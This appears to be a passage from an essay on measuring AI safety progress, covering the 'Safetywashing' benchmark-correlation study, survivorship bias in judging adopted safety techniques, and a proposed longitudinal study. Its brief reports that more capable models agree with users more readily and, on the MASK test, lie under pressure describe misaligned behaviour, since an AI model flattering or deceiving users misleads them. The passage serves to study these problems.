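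Developers could defend a widely adopted technique by pointing to its results on safety benchmarks, standard tests of properties such as truthfulness or resistance to misuse. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated whether such tests measure anything beyond a model's general ability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety.

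They first gave each of 26 chat models a capabilities score, based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score came from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test results that varies most between models. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation across all 12 tests. They then compared the capabilities scores with the models' results on each safety benchmark, with scores arranged so that higher always meant safer.

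For the comparison they used Spearman's correlation, which depends only on how the models rank. With *n* models and no ties it is

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capabilities and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = .80.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
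|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages, used in research on supervising AI | .89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | .82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | .81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | .79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | .33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −.31 |
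| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge relevant to weapons | −.88 |

The capabilities tests had an average correlation of about .68 with one another, so TruthfulQA and MT-Bench tracked general ability at least as closely as a typical capabilities test does. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capabilities and the computing power used in training. Where the correlations were negative, more capable models did worse on safety, because they knew more about weapons and agreed with users more readily.

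Suppose a developer releases a larger model trained with a new honesty technique, and its score on TruthfulQA rises from 50 to 65. If the larger model would have scored 63 without the technique, the technique added only 2 of the 15 points. Other companies that saw only the published scores might adopt the technique because of a gain that came mostly from scale.

An obvious solution is to compare the same model with and without the technique. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers have often ignored conventions of this kind, and that a popular benchmark puts developers under pressure to raise their scores by any means. Their example is BBQ, a test of bias. Its creators included questions with clear answers only for comparison with the ambiguous ones. Scores on the clear questions correlated .77 with capabilities, but Google DeepMind still reported them as a measure of safety.

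The researchers treat a correlation below .40 as low, but with only 26 models, a measured correlation of .40 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to .7. Some of the models belonged to the same families, which makes the estimates even less certain. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may be different for current ones. The study also suggests that companies safetywash for publicity and academics for grants, but it didn't measure anyone's motives.

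A benchmark that correlates highly with model capability can still be useful for research on a safety technique. Khan and colleagues (2024) used QuALITY to test debate, with judges who couldn't see the passage that the questions were about. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after two models had debated the question, compared with 60 per cent without help from the models. This improvement is evidence about debate, even though a more capable model would also do better at QuALITY on its own.

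Researchers have since followed the recommendation to design tests that depend less on capabilities. In 2025 Ren and several of the same colleagues released MASK, which first establishes a model's beliefs and then pressures the model to contradict them. Larger models were more accurate on this test but not more honest. MASK therefore separates accuracy from honesty, which TruthfulQA had largely combined, though it covers only one aspect of safety.

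### The techniques nobody used

Even with perfect measures of safety and cost, someone who studied only successful techniques could draw the wrong conclusion about why they succeeded. Suppose that developers have widely adopted eight safety techniques, seven of them cheap, and rejected 32 others. To judge whether being cheap helped the seven succeed, we also need to know how many of the rejected techniques were cheap.

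| Rejected techniques that were cheap | Cheap techniques adopted | Expensive techniques adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 26 of 32 | 7 of 33 (21%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| 8 of 32 | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 of 25 (4%) |

In the first case, cheapness barely predicts success. If developers had adopted one more of the expensive techniques, the expensive ones would have had the higher success rate, 2 of 7 (29 per cent). In the second case, a cheap technique is almost twelve times as likely to succeed as an expensive one. The eight successful techniques are the same in both cases, so studying them more closely would not show which case is true.

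Comparing capability evaluations, data filtering, sparse autoencoders and formal guarantees has a version of this problem because all four are well known, even though developers have not adopted formal guarantees. Hundreds of other ideas may have disappeared after a single paper, and some of them may have been as cheap and easy to try as capability evaluations.

### Following techniques forward

A defender of diffusion theory can reply that these are faults in how people have used it. Rogers's definitions don't imply that a popular innovation is good, and he explicitly defines relative advantage by what adopters perceive. He also recommended studying failures alongside successes, asking people why they rejected an innovation, and collecting data while it was still spreading. This reply is fair, but better data on adoption would still not show whether a technique reduced risk, which researchers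 would have to measure separately.

A study of AI safety techniques that avoided most of these faults could work as follows:

1. Researchers list every safety technique published in one year at chosen conferences, on company websites and on research forums. They write the rules for inclusion beforehand, so that nobody can leave out the obscure ones later.
2. Engineers who don't work on the techniques rate each one on Rogers's five attributes and estimate its cost.
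3. Every six months for five years, the researchers ask several people at each developer whether they have tried the technique, used it in one release or made it routine. They check the answers against internal records.
4. When a developer rejects or drops a technique, the researchers immediately record the reasons given by the engineers who tested it and by the managers who decided.
5. Independent testers compare the same model with and without each technique, including the techniques that nobody adopted. They also record who bears the costs, such as users whose harmless requests it blocks.

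Developers might refuse to take part unless the researchers agreed to publish only combined results. The interviews could also change what they were meant to measure. An engineer who hears about the same technique every six months may become curious and try it. When Rogers ran a study of this kind, the agency promoting the innovation used his early results to change its strategy, which altered the process he was studying.

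The independent tests could show whether a technique makes a model harder to misuse or less likely to deceive its users. Catastrophes are too rare to count, so the researchers would have to argue separately that a model which does better on the tests is also less likely to cause one.

The study would need to include many techniques. Suppose that half are cheap, and that developers adopt 30 per cent of the cheap ones and 10 per cent of the rest. With 40 techniques, they would adopt six cheap ones and two expensive ones. If cost had no effect on adoption, at least six of the eight adopted techniques would still be cheap about 12 per cent of the time. With 200 techniques, a gap at least this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

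Researchers could also check whether developers tend to choose the techniques that work. Suppose 40 of the 200 techniques become routine. If 20 of those 40 reduce risk in the tests, and so do 80 of the other 160, adoption is no guide to quality. If the figures are 30 of 40 and 40 of 160, adoption is a fairly good sign, but developers are routinely using ten techniques that don't help and neglecting 40 that do.
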